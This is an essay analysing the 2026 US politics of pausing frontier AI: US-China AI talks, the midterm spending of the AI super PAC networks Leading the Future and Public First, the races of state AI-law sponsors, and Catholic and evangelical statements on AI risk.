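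An uncontrollable American AI model would be just as dangerous whether or not China was developing AI. That is a good reason for Americans to slow down, but it doesn't show that a pause by the United States alone would lower the total risk. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews a mathematical model in which races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A one-sided pause could produce such a race once the United States resumed development. Chinese developers might also respond to the pause by speeding up, which would make matters worse, though they might slow down too if they were mainly chasing the Americans.

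### What Chinese behavior shows so far

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Beijing's 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits that view, since it concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, told NPR that Beijing sees AI as "an existential race to win", WYSO reports. He wants more American investment, so he has a reason to make the rivalry sound urgent. Still, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working toward superintelligence, and a government can change its priorities quickly once a company shows what is possible.

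UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The dialogue was part of trade consultations, and the Chinese news agency Xinhua called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Trump and Xi then met in Washington, where their governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

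The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, which China's State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name uses Trump's new term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to the safety rules many Democrats want at home, but sharing test methods doesn't oblige any company to use them. Neither government has explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in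 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar found no public explanation of how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also concerns military use of AI, so both countries could honor it while training models as fast as they liked.

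Trump told the same summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd. The remarks are compatible if he means a deal with Xi rather than an international regulator. PauseAI's treaty would probably need inspectors, so Trump could oppose it as globalist regulation even if Xi supported it.

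Xi has so far asked for more coordination than Trump has offered, but that is weak evidence that he would stop Chinese AI development. China has long called for nuclear disarmament while enlarging its own arsenal. Its record in the trade truce is somewhat more encouraging. After Washington tightened chip controls in November, China's Commerce Ministry complained that the United States had broken an understanding, but it still extended the suspension of its own limits on mineral exports. However, nobody can check a promise not to train a model as easily as a buyer can check whether a shipment of gallium has arrived.

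The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, describing the American aim as "strategic stability". Mutual limits on AI might fit that aim, but neither president has proposed them.

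### Whether "beat China" persuades voters

A pollster could test how much the race argument affects public support for a pause by describing the same pause to three random groups and comparing their support. One group would hear that China would continue developing AI, another that China would stop too, and the third would hear nothing about China.

The closest experiment comes from *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, for which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018. They randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about staying ahead of China, a warning about an arms race, an appeal to common humanity or no message. They then asked how far people agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China. People who had read the warning agreed more strongly with cooperation than with investment. The experiment gives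 campaigners some reason to talk about the dangers of racing, but it didn't measure support for a pause, and it took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

A newer experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), leaves out competition from China. It uses a conjoint design, in which researchers vary several features of a proposed rule at once to see which ones change people's choices. In a separate question on whether AI needs regulation, support was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Many Chinese people therefore seem to want rules, but this is little evidence of whether their government would accept a pause.

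The Fox survey that Balara described mentioned the rivalry with China, and respondents still favored caution by a wide margin. But "careful" is an attractive word, and respondents weren't asked to suppose that caution would let China win.

After the midterms, some strategists concluded that the race message had failed. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology and telecoms clients, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated "in places that it really needed to". She may be right, since Republicans who used the message lost in states with large data center projects. But voters were also angry about prices and corruption that year. Joynes cited general polling on AI and data centers rather than any test of the message, and lobbyists and strategists have their own reasons to blame a slogan for a defeat.

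Republicans mostly used the slogan to defend data centers. If someone in Ohio complains about her electricity bill, telling her that it will help beat China is a poor answer. The slogan might work better against a pause, because opponents could argue that Chinese companies would carry on while American ones stopped. No national campaign has yet spent much money making that case, and support for a pause might fall once one does.

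### Why officials take the race more seriously

Voters can like the idea of slowing down without having to explain what happens next, but an official who votes for a pause would have to answer for it if China announced a better model six months later. Voting against a pause is also risky, though many other people would share the blame if AI caused a disaster. Letting development continue is therefore politically safer, even for an official who privately thinks the two dangers are about equal.

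Government institutions also have far more experience dealing with rival countries than with software that people can't control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. No advisory body of the same standing has spent years telling Congress how to stop AI development.

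Still, officials also act on concerns other than the race. In September, Jeffries called for immediate action in line with AI leaders' appeals for "slowing things down", even though Johnson was warning that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium. Schumer asked that month for a classified briefing on both the testing of frontier models and China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times. He evidently thinks senators can worry about both threats at once. Neither he nor Jeffries had to choose between them, because neither was proposing a pause.

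In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, VOA reports. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly smarter system. Ansari is another supporter of a pause in the House, but she did not say in her statement what China would do.

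Trump, the official whose view matters most, described the race in simple terms to technology executives in September. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he said in a recording included in McQue's report. Sanders told her that Trump might still be persuadable because "he changes his mind every day". If so, a deal with Xi seems more likely to persuade him than a warning about extinction. Trump has called the warning a hoax, but he has never objected in principle to a deal in which China gives something up too.

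## What happens to politicians who champion restraint?

A legislator who wants AI companies to slow down has to answer the argument about China, and may also face an expensive campaign to unseat her. In 2026, three politicians who had written state AI laws ran for the House of Representatives. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won. Alex Bores of New York lost his primary after allies of the AI industry spent $8 million against him. All three had sponsored safety rules rather than a pause, so their races are only weak evidence of what would happen to someone who campaigned for one.

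### The two networks

Most of the AI money came from two networks of super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic and people close to it. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

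NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and that Public First, by its own count, spent more than $63 million. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' campaign money, found less in federal filings, counting $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks' totals are probably higher because they include spending on state races, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's next governor, Byron Donalds, and perhaps advertising that doesn't count as federal election spending.

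*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, the races that decided control of Congress. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Primaries suit single-issue groups because few people vote in them, and in a safe district the winner is almost certain of the seat. Leading the Future also thinks early money can shape a candidate's approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

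Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The money was unlikely to change those results, but it might give the network access to people who will be in Congress anyway. Such access helps a group that wants to stop or weaken a bill more than it helps one that needs to pass a bill.

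Public First looks for candidates with a record on AI. It spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, through a close primary in North Carolina. It also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks. But because it wanted to support both parties, it sometimes opposed Democrats in close races. In Florida's 25th District it spent about $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won.

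### Alex Bores

Bores, a former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating lower fines. In his campaign for Congress, Bores proposed independent safety tests for frontier models and emergency plans, including a possible kill switch, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. His agenda didn't include a pause.

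By the June primary, Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed. Its advertisements attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that helps the government enforce immigration law. Bores says he quit over the company's immigration work. The attack was odd because Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, is one of Leading the Future's donors (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

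Public First spent about $15 million to support Bores. Other groups, including one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, brought the total to about $18 million, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for both Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both endorsed him. Another former boss, Michael Bloomberg, put $10 million into a super PAC for him, according to *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026). Adding that to Leading the Future's $8 million makes the outside money for and against Bores about equal.

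The attack may have helped Bores. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), published shortly before the vote, the heavy advertising had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. He lost by four points, so $8 million could have made the difference, but nobody knows how he would have done if Leading the Future had ignored him.

The industry also didn't get a congressman who opposes regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech, he told the two companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

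### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Wiener wrote the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the weaker one that Newsom signed a year later, which became one of the first American laws on frontier AI. Wiener then ran for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, UA.News reports.

Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost a decade and was better known for laws that make it easier to build housing than for his work on AI. His win is still a reason not to generalize from Bores's defeat. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and its voters elected the author of the most fiercely contested AI bill in the country.

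Rutinel was a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. The law dealt more with how companies use AI than with how they train frontier models. Rutinel spent the last six months of his campaign defending an approach his state had retreated from in May. He still made his work on AI laws central to his bid, according to Miller and colleagues. Public First backed him too.

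Rutinel's district, north of Denver, is much more competitive than Wiener's or Bores's. The Republican Gabe Evans won it by less than a percentage point in 2024, when Republicans won the national House vote by about three points. In 2026 Democrats won the national vote by about 11 points, and with a swing that large, almost any Democrat would have won the district. Rutinel's win therefore shows that a candidate with a record of regulating AI can win a swing district, but it is poor evidence that the record won him votes.

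### Why 85% and 59% don't measure influence

In NDTV Profit's first count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future had won (about 85%), compared with 10 of 17 for Public First (about 59%). Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided, including Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Hickenlooper later listed Mississippi among the Democrats' victories, so she evidently lost, which leaves Leading the Future with 41 or 42 wins.

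The comparison makes Leading the Future look far more effective, but a network can raise its win rate just by backing more people who are going to win anyway:

win rate = (share of picks in safe seats × win rate there) + (share in close races × win rate there)

Suppose one network makes 80% of its picks in safe seats, where it wins 98% of the time, and wins only a third of its close races. A second makes 10% of its picks in safe seats and wins 55% of its close races. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the real totals:

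| Network | Safe seats | Close races | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 × 98% | 0.20 × 33% | 85% |
| Second | 0.10 × 98% | 0.90 × 55% | 59% |

The second network does better in close races and worse overall.

Something similar happened with Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted of a success rate of roughly 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

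Leading the Future's riskier bets also went badly. In its largest bet on a competitive general election, one of its arms and an allied committee spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Trump had carried by 18. Republicans whom Leading the Future supported in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

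Contested primaries also distort the win rates, because a group can avoid losing them by choosing front-runners. By July, according to CNBC, 25 of Leading the Future's candidates had won their primaries and one had lost, while Public First had won everywhere except in New York. Public First took on a hard race when it backed Bores, and his defeat counts as a single loss even though it cost about $15 million. Leading the Future's campaign against him isn't counted among its 41 wins, which cover only candidates it supported.

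White's *Election results* reports that crypto and AI super PACs together achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that only 72% of their primary money was on the winning side. Neither figure shows what the money caused. That would require comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't.

### Did Bores's defeat frighten other politicians?

A super PAC can frighten politicians who watched a race even if it doesn't change the result. Adam Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Leading the Future's message was that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First's was that it will help them.

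Bores warned that the attack would deter other lawmakers. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on a forum for effective altruists, also argued that his defeat would make future politicians less likely to regulate AI. The fear was reasonable, because the method had seemed to work for the crypto industry. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024 and took credit when he lost. But Brown won a Senate seat two years later, even though the industry spent $64 million to keep him out.

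Members of Congress continued to sponsor AI rules after Bores's defeat. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill the next month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Sanders and Casar proposed a pause and a ban in September. This suggests that the defeat did not frighten Congress, but the attack on Hugging Face and September's resignations and warnings also gave legislators strong new reasons to act. Some may have been frightened by the Bores race but more frightened by the news.

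Deterrence is also hard to detect because nobody can count the bills that state legislators decided not to write, or know which clauses they dropped to avoid attracting attention. A better test would compare legislators who expect a difficult primary with those who don't, before and after June 2026. Most members of Congress have safe seats and plenty of money, so the people most likely to back down are state legislators who hope to run for Congress, as Bores did.

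Donors showed clearer signs of second thoughts. Brockman backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, NDTV Profit reports. The network's only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway, distanced himself from it in October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which supports regulation, thinks the larger sum spent supporting Bores undermined the plan to intimidate lawmakers.

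Some politicians also took Leading the Future's money without adopting its views. Donalds supported state AI regulation, which the group's funders oppose, and Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, said the money was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. He could still be right, since the favors he expects would be things like a weaker clause or a bill that never leaves committee.

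### Regulation with Anthropic's money

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go toward elections, as Sledge notes, but Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own. The restriction matters less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for the group's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent almost $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

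Anthropic says it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums. Molly White told WYSU (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", as well as their different views of safety. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely want rules, and those rules may also cost Anthropic less than they cost a rival that has spent less on safety.

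People who want a pause object to Anthropic's money for a different reason, which is that Anthropic is one of the companies they want to stop. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of StopAI, went on a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that the company stop building more powerful AI. From that point of view, Anthropic's money could do harm by making audited development look like the responsible alternative to a halt. But the money has also helped elect people like Wiener, who took catastrophic risk seriously before most politicians had heard of it. Such people may be easier to persuade of a pause later than the candidates they defeated.

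The money can also embarrass the candidates it is meant to help, for instance when a candidate runs against "AI billionaires" while some of them pay for her advertisements. Leading the Future attacked Bores for the support he received from its rivals, and Lasher could present himself as independent of both companies.

### The prospects of those who back a pause

The sponsors of the pause bill took little electoral risk in 2026. Sanders won a six-year term in 2024, so he wasn't on the ballot. Casar ran in heavily Democratic Austin and introduced the bill in September, six months after the Texas primary. He called the midterm results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", but primary voters have yet to judge him on the pause. Representative Ansari didn't call for a pause until after the election.

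El-Sayed took a larger risk by campaigning for a ban on superintelligence in Michigan, a swing state, and he won. It was a very good year for Democrats, and he raised and spent far more than his opponent, Mike Rogers, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Rogers had also called for slowing AI development, so voters who disliked the idea had no obvious alternative. El-Sayed's win shows that a Democrat can support a ban in a swing state and still win.

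The main danger for a future candidate is that she might face the same opponents as Bores without the same supporters. Public First could defend Bores because Anthropic can accept the RAISE Act, but a pause would stop Anthropic's work too, and Amodei opposes one. A candidate who made a pause her main issue might therefore attract $8 million in attacks and far less than $15 million in support. Leading the Future ended the midterms with just over $20 million and plans to spend again in 2028.

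Another possible source of help is Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers launched in June 2026 with money from tech workers. It spent more than $1 million apiece opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and Aaron Flint, the Republican in Montana, and both lost. But it had only about $400,000 in the bank at midyear, and it campaigns for safety rules and workers' rights, not a pause.

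For now, politicians can talk about extinction without taking on the political risk of backing a pause. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, criticized "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their AI could wipe out humanity. He won easily and was not an original sponsor of the pause bill.

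## Can religious leaders supply the allies the movement lacks?

Bishops don't run for office, so an AI super PAC can't spend millions to unseat them, as it can with members of Congress. Clergy also speak every week to voters in both parties, which few pause campaigners can do. Since 2025 several religious leaders have warned about AI in strong terms. Most ask for safety rules, a slower pace or a ban on autonomous weapons. Two evangelical pastors have come closer than the Vatican to asking for a ban on superintelligence.

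### What the Vatican asks for

Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* ("old and new things") in January 2025, under Pope Francis. According to The Boston Pilot's *Old and new*, the document calls AI "a tool, not a person" and denies that it can think. It says people should remain responsible for what AI does, and it repeats Francis's call to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without a human decision. It also says the existential risk that some researchers see in AI "demands serious attention", but it doesn't conclude that anyone should stop building AI. In his peace message for January 2024, Francis had already asked for a binding international treaty to regulate AI, not halt it.

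Pope Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, chose his name partly because Leo XIII had written about the industrial revolution in the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. He told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labor". A month later, in a message to technology executives, he asked for an ethical framework and emphasized the harm AI could do to children (Fortune, 2025).

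Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. Leo asked governments for "robust legal frameworks", independent oversight, and protection for workers and children. He wanted AI companies to compete less fiercely and didn't want private owners to have sole control of the data. He also called for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". The Straits Times treated that line as the main news in *Pope Leo urges world to ‘slow down’ on AI*.

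Pope Leo used the word "disarm" most at the launch. NHPR's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes him explaining that disarming AI means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, both military and economic, and "does not mean renouncing technology". He thought regulation alone was insufficient, which goes further than most Democrats do, but he named no level of capability at which companies should stop and no conditions for starting again. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, argued that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the alarm of September. This is fair if a pause means any deliberate slowing, but by that standard Amodei supports a pause too.

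Leo spoke more directly about extinction on 28 September, when reporters on his flight home from France asked him about catastrophic risk. He said that he wasn't in "panic mode" but that experts' concerns were not "fake news", a clear reply to Trump's "hoax". According to Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'*, he wanted to keep AI from ever being able to destroy humanity. A ban on superintelligence would serve that aim, but the means he mentioned were dialogue, study, investigation, limits on the technology and government regulation.

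A month later, the campaigners had a chance to persuade him in person, when the Future of Life Institute and the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, held a joint meeting in Rome on 30 October. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Stuart Russell told the meeting that the leading developers admit their success could well kill everyone on Earth. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, asked the Vatican for strong moral leadership.

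In his address Leo said the most urgent task was to find international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice. Mint's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he wanted them to provide shared standards, independent oversight, and ways to challenge decisions and repair harm. He asked the governments due to meet in Geneva in November to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons. NDTV's *Pope Leo XIV Says AI Must Remain A Tool Under Human Supervision* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must guide AI and "when necessary, reject its applications". Rejecting an application, such as a weapon, does not require a laboratory to stop training the model behind it.

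Leo's most useful remark for campaigners was that a reliable system is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can foresee or control. If today's frontier models fit the second description, as their critics believe, the remark comes close to an argument for a pause, though Leo did not draw that conclusion himself. By 2 December he was urging Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates to ensure AI becomes 'an instrument'*.

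### Evangelicals and other faiths

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, with about 12 million members. At its annual meeting in June 2023, delegates passed a resolution asking government and industry leaders to develop, regulate and use AI with "the utmost care and discernment". They also wanted Christians to help shape the technology early rather than react to it later. The resolution expresses the delegates' view and doesn't bind any congregation.

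The convention's public policy arm had published a longer statement of principles in 2019. The evangelical leaders who signed it expected AI to surpass many human abilities but affirmed that no advance would usurp God as the creator of life. They wrote about medicine, bias, sex, work, privacy and war, and accepted continued AI development.

In May 2025 two pastors with ties to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in an open letter to him. Moore had advised Trump on evangelical affairs, and Rodriguez leads a large network of Hispanic churches. They wanted the United States to lead in AI and favored rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They suggested that Trump appoint advisers to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

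Moore and Rodriguez rejected roughly what Sanders and Casar want to outlaw, but they proposed no law. They objected to machines beyond control, so a company that claimed its superintelligence was under control could say it had met their condition.

Other faiths have mostly joined efforts to set ethical principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM signed the *Rome Call for AI Ethics* in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of Buddhism, Hinduism and other religions followed in Hiroshima in 2024. The signatories promise transparency, fairness, accountability and privacy. The World Council of Churches, whose members are mainly Protestant and Orthodox, issued a statement against the "unregulated development" of AI in 2023. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints adopted principles in 2024 that apply only to its own use of AI.

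| Statement | Main requests | Pause on frontier AI | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Baptist resolution, June 2023 | Careful development and regulation | No | No |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Human responsibility; no lethal autonomous weapons | No | No |
| Moore and Rodriguez's letter, May 2025 | Fast work on useful tools; White House advisers on ethics | No | In principle, without a proposed law |
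| *Magnifica humanitas*, May 2026 | Strong laws, independent oversight, less competition | A slowdown with no threshold | No |
| Leo's address, October 2026 | International oversight; no lethal autonomous weapons | No | No |

Individual clergy sometimes go further than their institutions. For example, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence, but his signature does not commit the pope or the Franciscans.

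### How believers view AI

American Christians are wary of AI, at least in church. Barna, a polling firm that studies religion, found in 2023 that about a fifth of them thought AI was good for the Christian church, while half disagreed. They were also less hopeful than other adults that AI would do good in the world. In 2025 Pew found that about seven in ten Americans wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God.

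Neither survey measured support for a pause, and a person who doesn't want a chatbot to write sermons may be happy for it to design drugs. Religion is also correlated with party and age. White evangelicals are mostly Republicans, who rate AI's risks lower than Democrats do, so a simple comparison of religious groups would partly measure partisanship. A better survey would compare support for a pause among churchgoing Republicans and Republicans who seldom attend church.

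### What churches can and can't deliver

A legislator who has never met a PauseAI volunteer may dismiss one who warns that machines could kill everyone as a crank, but will find it harder to dismiss a pope. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, as were about 150 members of the Congress elected in 2024, from both parties. Pope Leo XIV also has direct access to some lawmakers. In August he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network and called AI "one of the defining questions of our age" (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026).

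Evangelical pastors can reach people Bernie Sanders can't. About eight in ten white evangelical voters chose Trump in 2024, and many of them would distrust a warning about AI from a socialist senator but listen to one from their own pastor.

Congregations also have meeting rooms, mailing lists and members who already know one another. During the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, Black churches hosted the mass meetings, raised money and helped run the car pools that kept people off segregated buses for more than a year. PauseAI has nothing comparable. But local ministers in Montgomery chose to do that work, and a parish does not organize simply because church leaders issue an encyclical or pass a resolution.

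Campaigners can't count on churches at election time either. Federal tax law forbids churches to campaign for candidates, although the tax agency told a court in 2025 that it would not apply the ban to pastors who address their own congregations. Others may mobilise religious voters instead. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the independent Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo, asked readers to pledge to be "Pope Leo voters" on 3 November and offered them voter guides. The newsletter also reports that some of AI's financiers are hostile to the pope. Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors, mocked Leo online in 2025 and then deleted the post, and the investor Peter Thiel said that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists".

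Pope Leo has little influence over the Chinese Communist Party, which is a serious weakness in an ally for a treaty. Matthew Sanders, who runs a company that makes AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service that a pope who asked for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because AI is a geopolitical contest. Sanders isn't neutral, since he sells AI, but JD Vance, the most powerful Catholic in American politics, has a similar worry. In a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, Vance said the Church was better equipped than the American government to provide moral leadership on AI, but he also asked what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't.

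### The bishops' letter on nuclear weapons

America's Catholic bishops have once before taken a position on a dangerous technology during an arms race. In November 1980 they decided to write about nuclear weapons and assigned the work to a committee of five under Archbishop Joseph Bernardin. It included Thomas Gumbleton, who led the Catholic peace group Pax Christi USA, and John O'Connor, a former navy chaplain. With both men on the committee, neither pacifists nor the military could easily say the bishops had ignored them.

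The committee heard dozens of witnesses, including Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, and published its drafts for anyone to criticize. The first appeared in June 1982. The second, that October, called for a "halt" to the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons systems. The third, in April 1983, changed "halt" to "curb". When the bishops met in Chicago in May, they put "halt" back and approved the letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9.

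They wanted the halt to be bilateral and verifiable, as did the nuclear freeze campaign. They opposed any first use of nuclear weapons and any deliberate attack on civilians. They accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, on condition that governments used the time to disarm.

The Reagan administration tried to change the bishops' letter. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser and a Catholic, wrote to Bernardin in November 1982 that the second draft misread American policy and overlooked American offers to reduce weapons. Officials then welcomed the milder third draft so warmly that Bernardin and the president of the bishops' conference publicly denied that they had come to share the government's view. After the final letter was published, Reagan avoided a fight and said that he and the bishops both wanted peace. The long dispute had given the letter far more publicity than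 church documents usually get, including a *Time* cover.

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, looked for an effect in the General Social Survey, which asks Americans every year or two whether the country spends too much on arms. Its 1983 interviews took place just before the bishops' final vote. About 32% of Catholics and a similar share of Protestants said "too much". A year later the Catholic figure was 54%, while the Protestant share had hardly changed.

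Protestants are a useful comparison because they had lived through the same year of news, so any cause of the change other than the letter would have had to affect Catholics and almost nobody else. The political scientist Kenneth Wald reexamined the evidence in 1992 and concluded that the letter's influence was more limited than Greeley had claimed. Opinion about military spending also isn't the same as opinion about a halt, and most Catholic voters backed Reagan in 1984.

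A bishops' letter on AI would probably change fewer minds today. About half of American Catholics went to Mass in a given week in the early 1980s, compared with about a third recently, and the Church's sexual abuse scandals have damaged the bishops' authority. But the drafting process could still help. If American bishops spent two years hearing from Russell, Amodei, Sacks and the unions, then argued in public over whether to write "halt" or "curb", they would give a pause the kind of attention Congress never has.

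### Do clergy change opinions or votes?

Newer evidence suggests that people are less willing to follow a religious leader who contradicts their party. Nan Li and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Hearing about the encyclical did not make people in general more worried about climate change. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than those who hadn't, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned. Conservative Catholics tended to resolve the conflict by trusting the pope less on the subject.

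Leo could easily have the same effect on AI. He and Trump had quarreled about the war in Iran before they disagreed about AI risk, and Trump has called him "terrible for Foreign Policy", according to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026). A conservative Catholic who hears the pope warn about AI may take it as another attack on the president.

Evangelical leaders might do better with Republicans, though persuading believers was not enough to win immigration reform. In 2013 a coalition of these leaders, the Evangelical Immigration Table, ran radio advertisements that made a biblical case for reform. The political scientist Michele Margolis later tested such a message in an experiment and found that it made evangelicals more favorable to reform. The Senate passed a reform bill in 2013 by 68 votes to 32, but the Republican leaders of the House, who controlled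 its agenda, never allowed a vote on it.

The best case of clergy influencing legislators themselves is probably Jubilee 2000, a church-based campaign to cancel poor countries' debts. It was named after the biblical year in which creditors forgive debts. The campaign won over conservative Christians in Congress, including Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and in 2000 Congress approved $435 million for debt relief. In a 2007 study of the campaign, the political scientist Joshua Busby argued that such appeals work best when the officials who can block a policy share the values behind it and the cost is low.

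A pause would cost far more than $435 million. Investors could lose hundreds of billions of dollars, and officials would fear losing ground to China. Safety rules for chatbots that talk to children are much more like debt relief because they cost little and appeal to values that Republicans and Democrats share.

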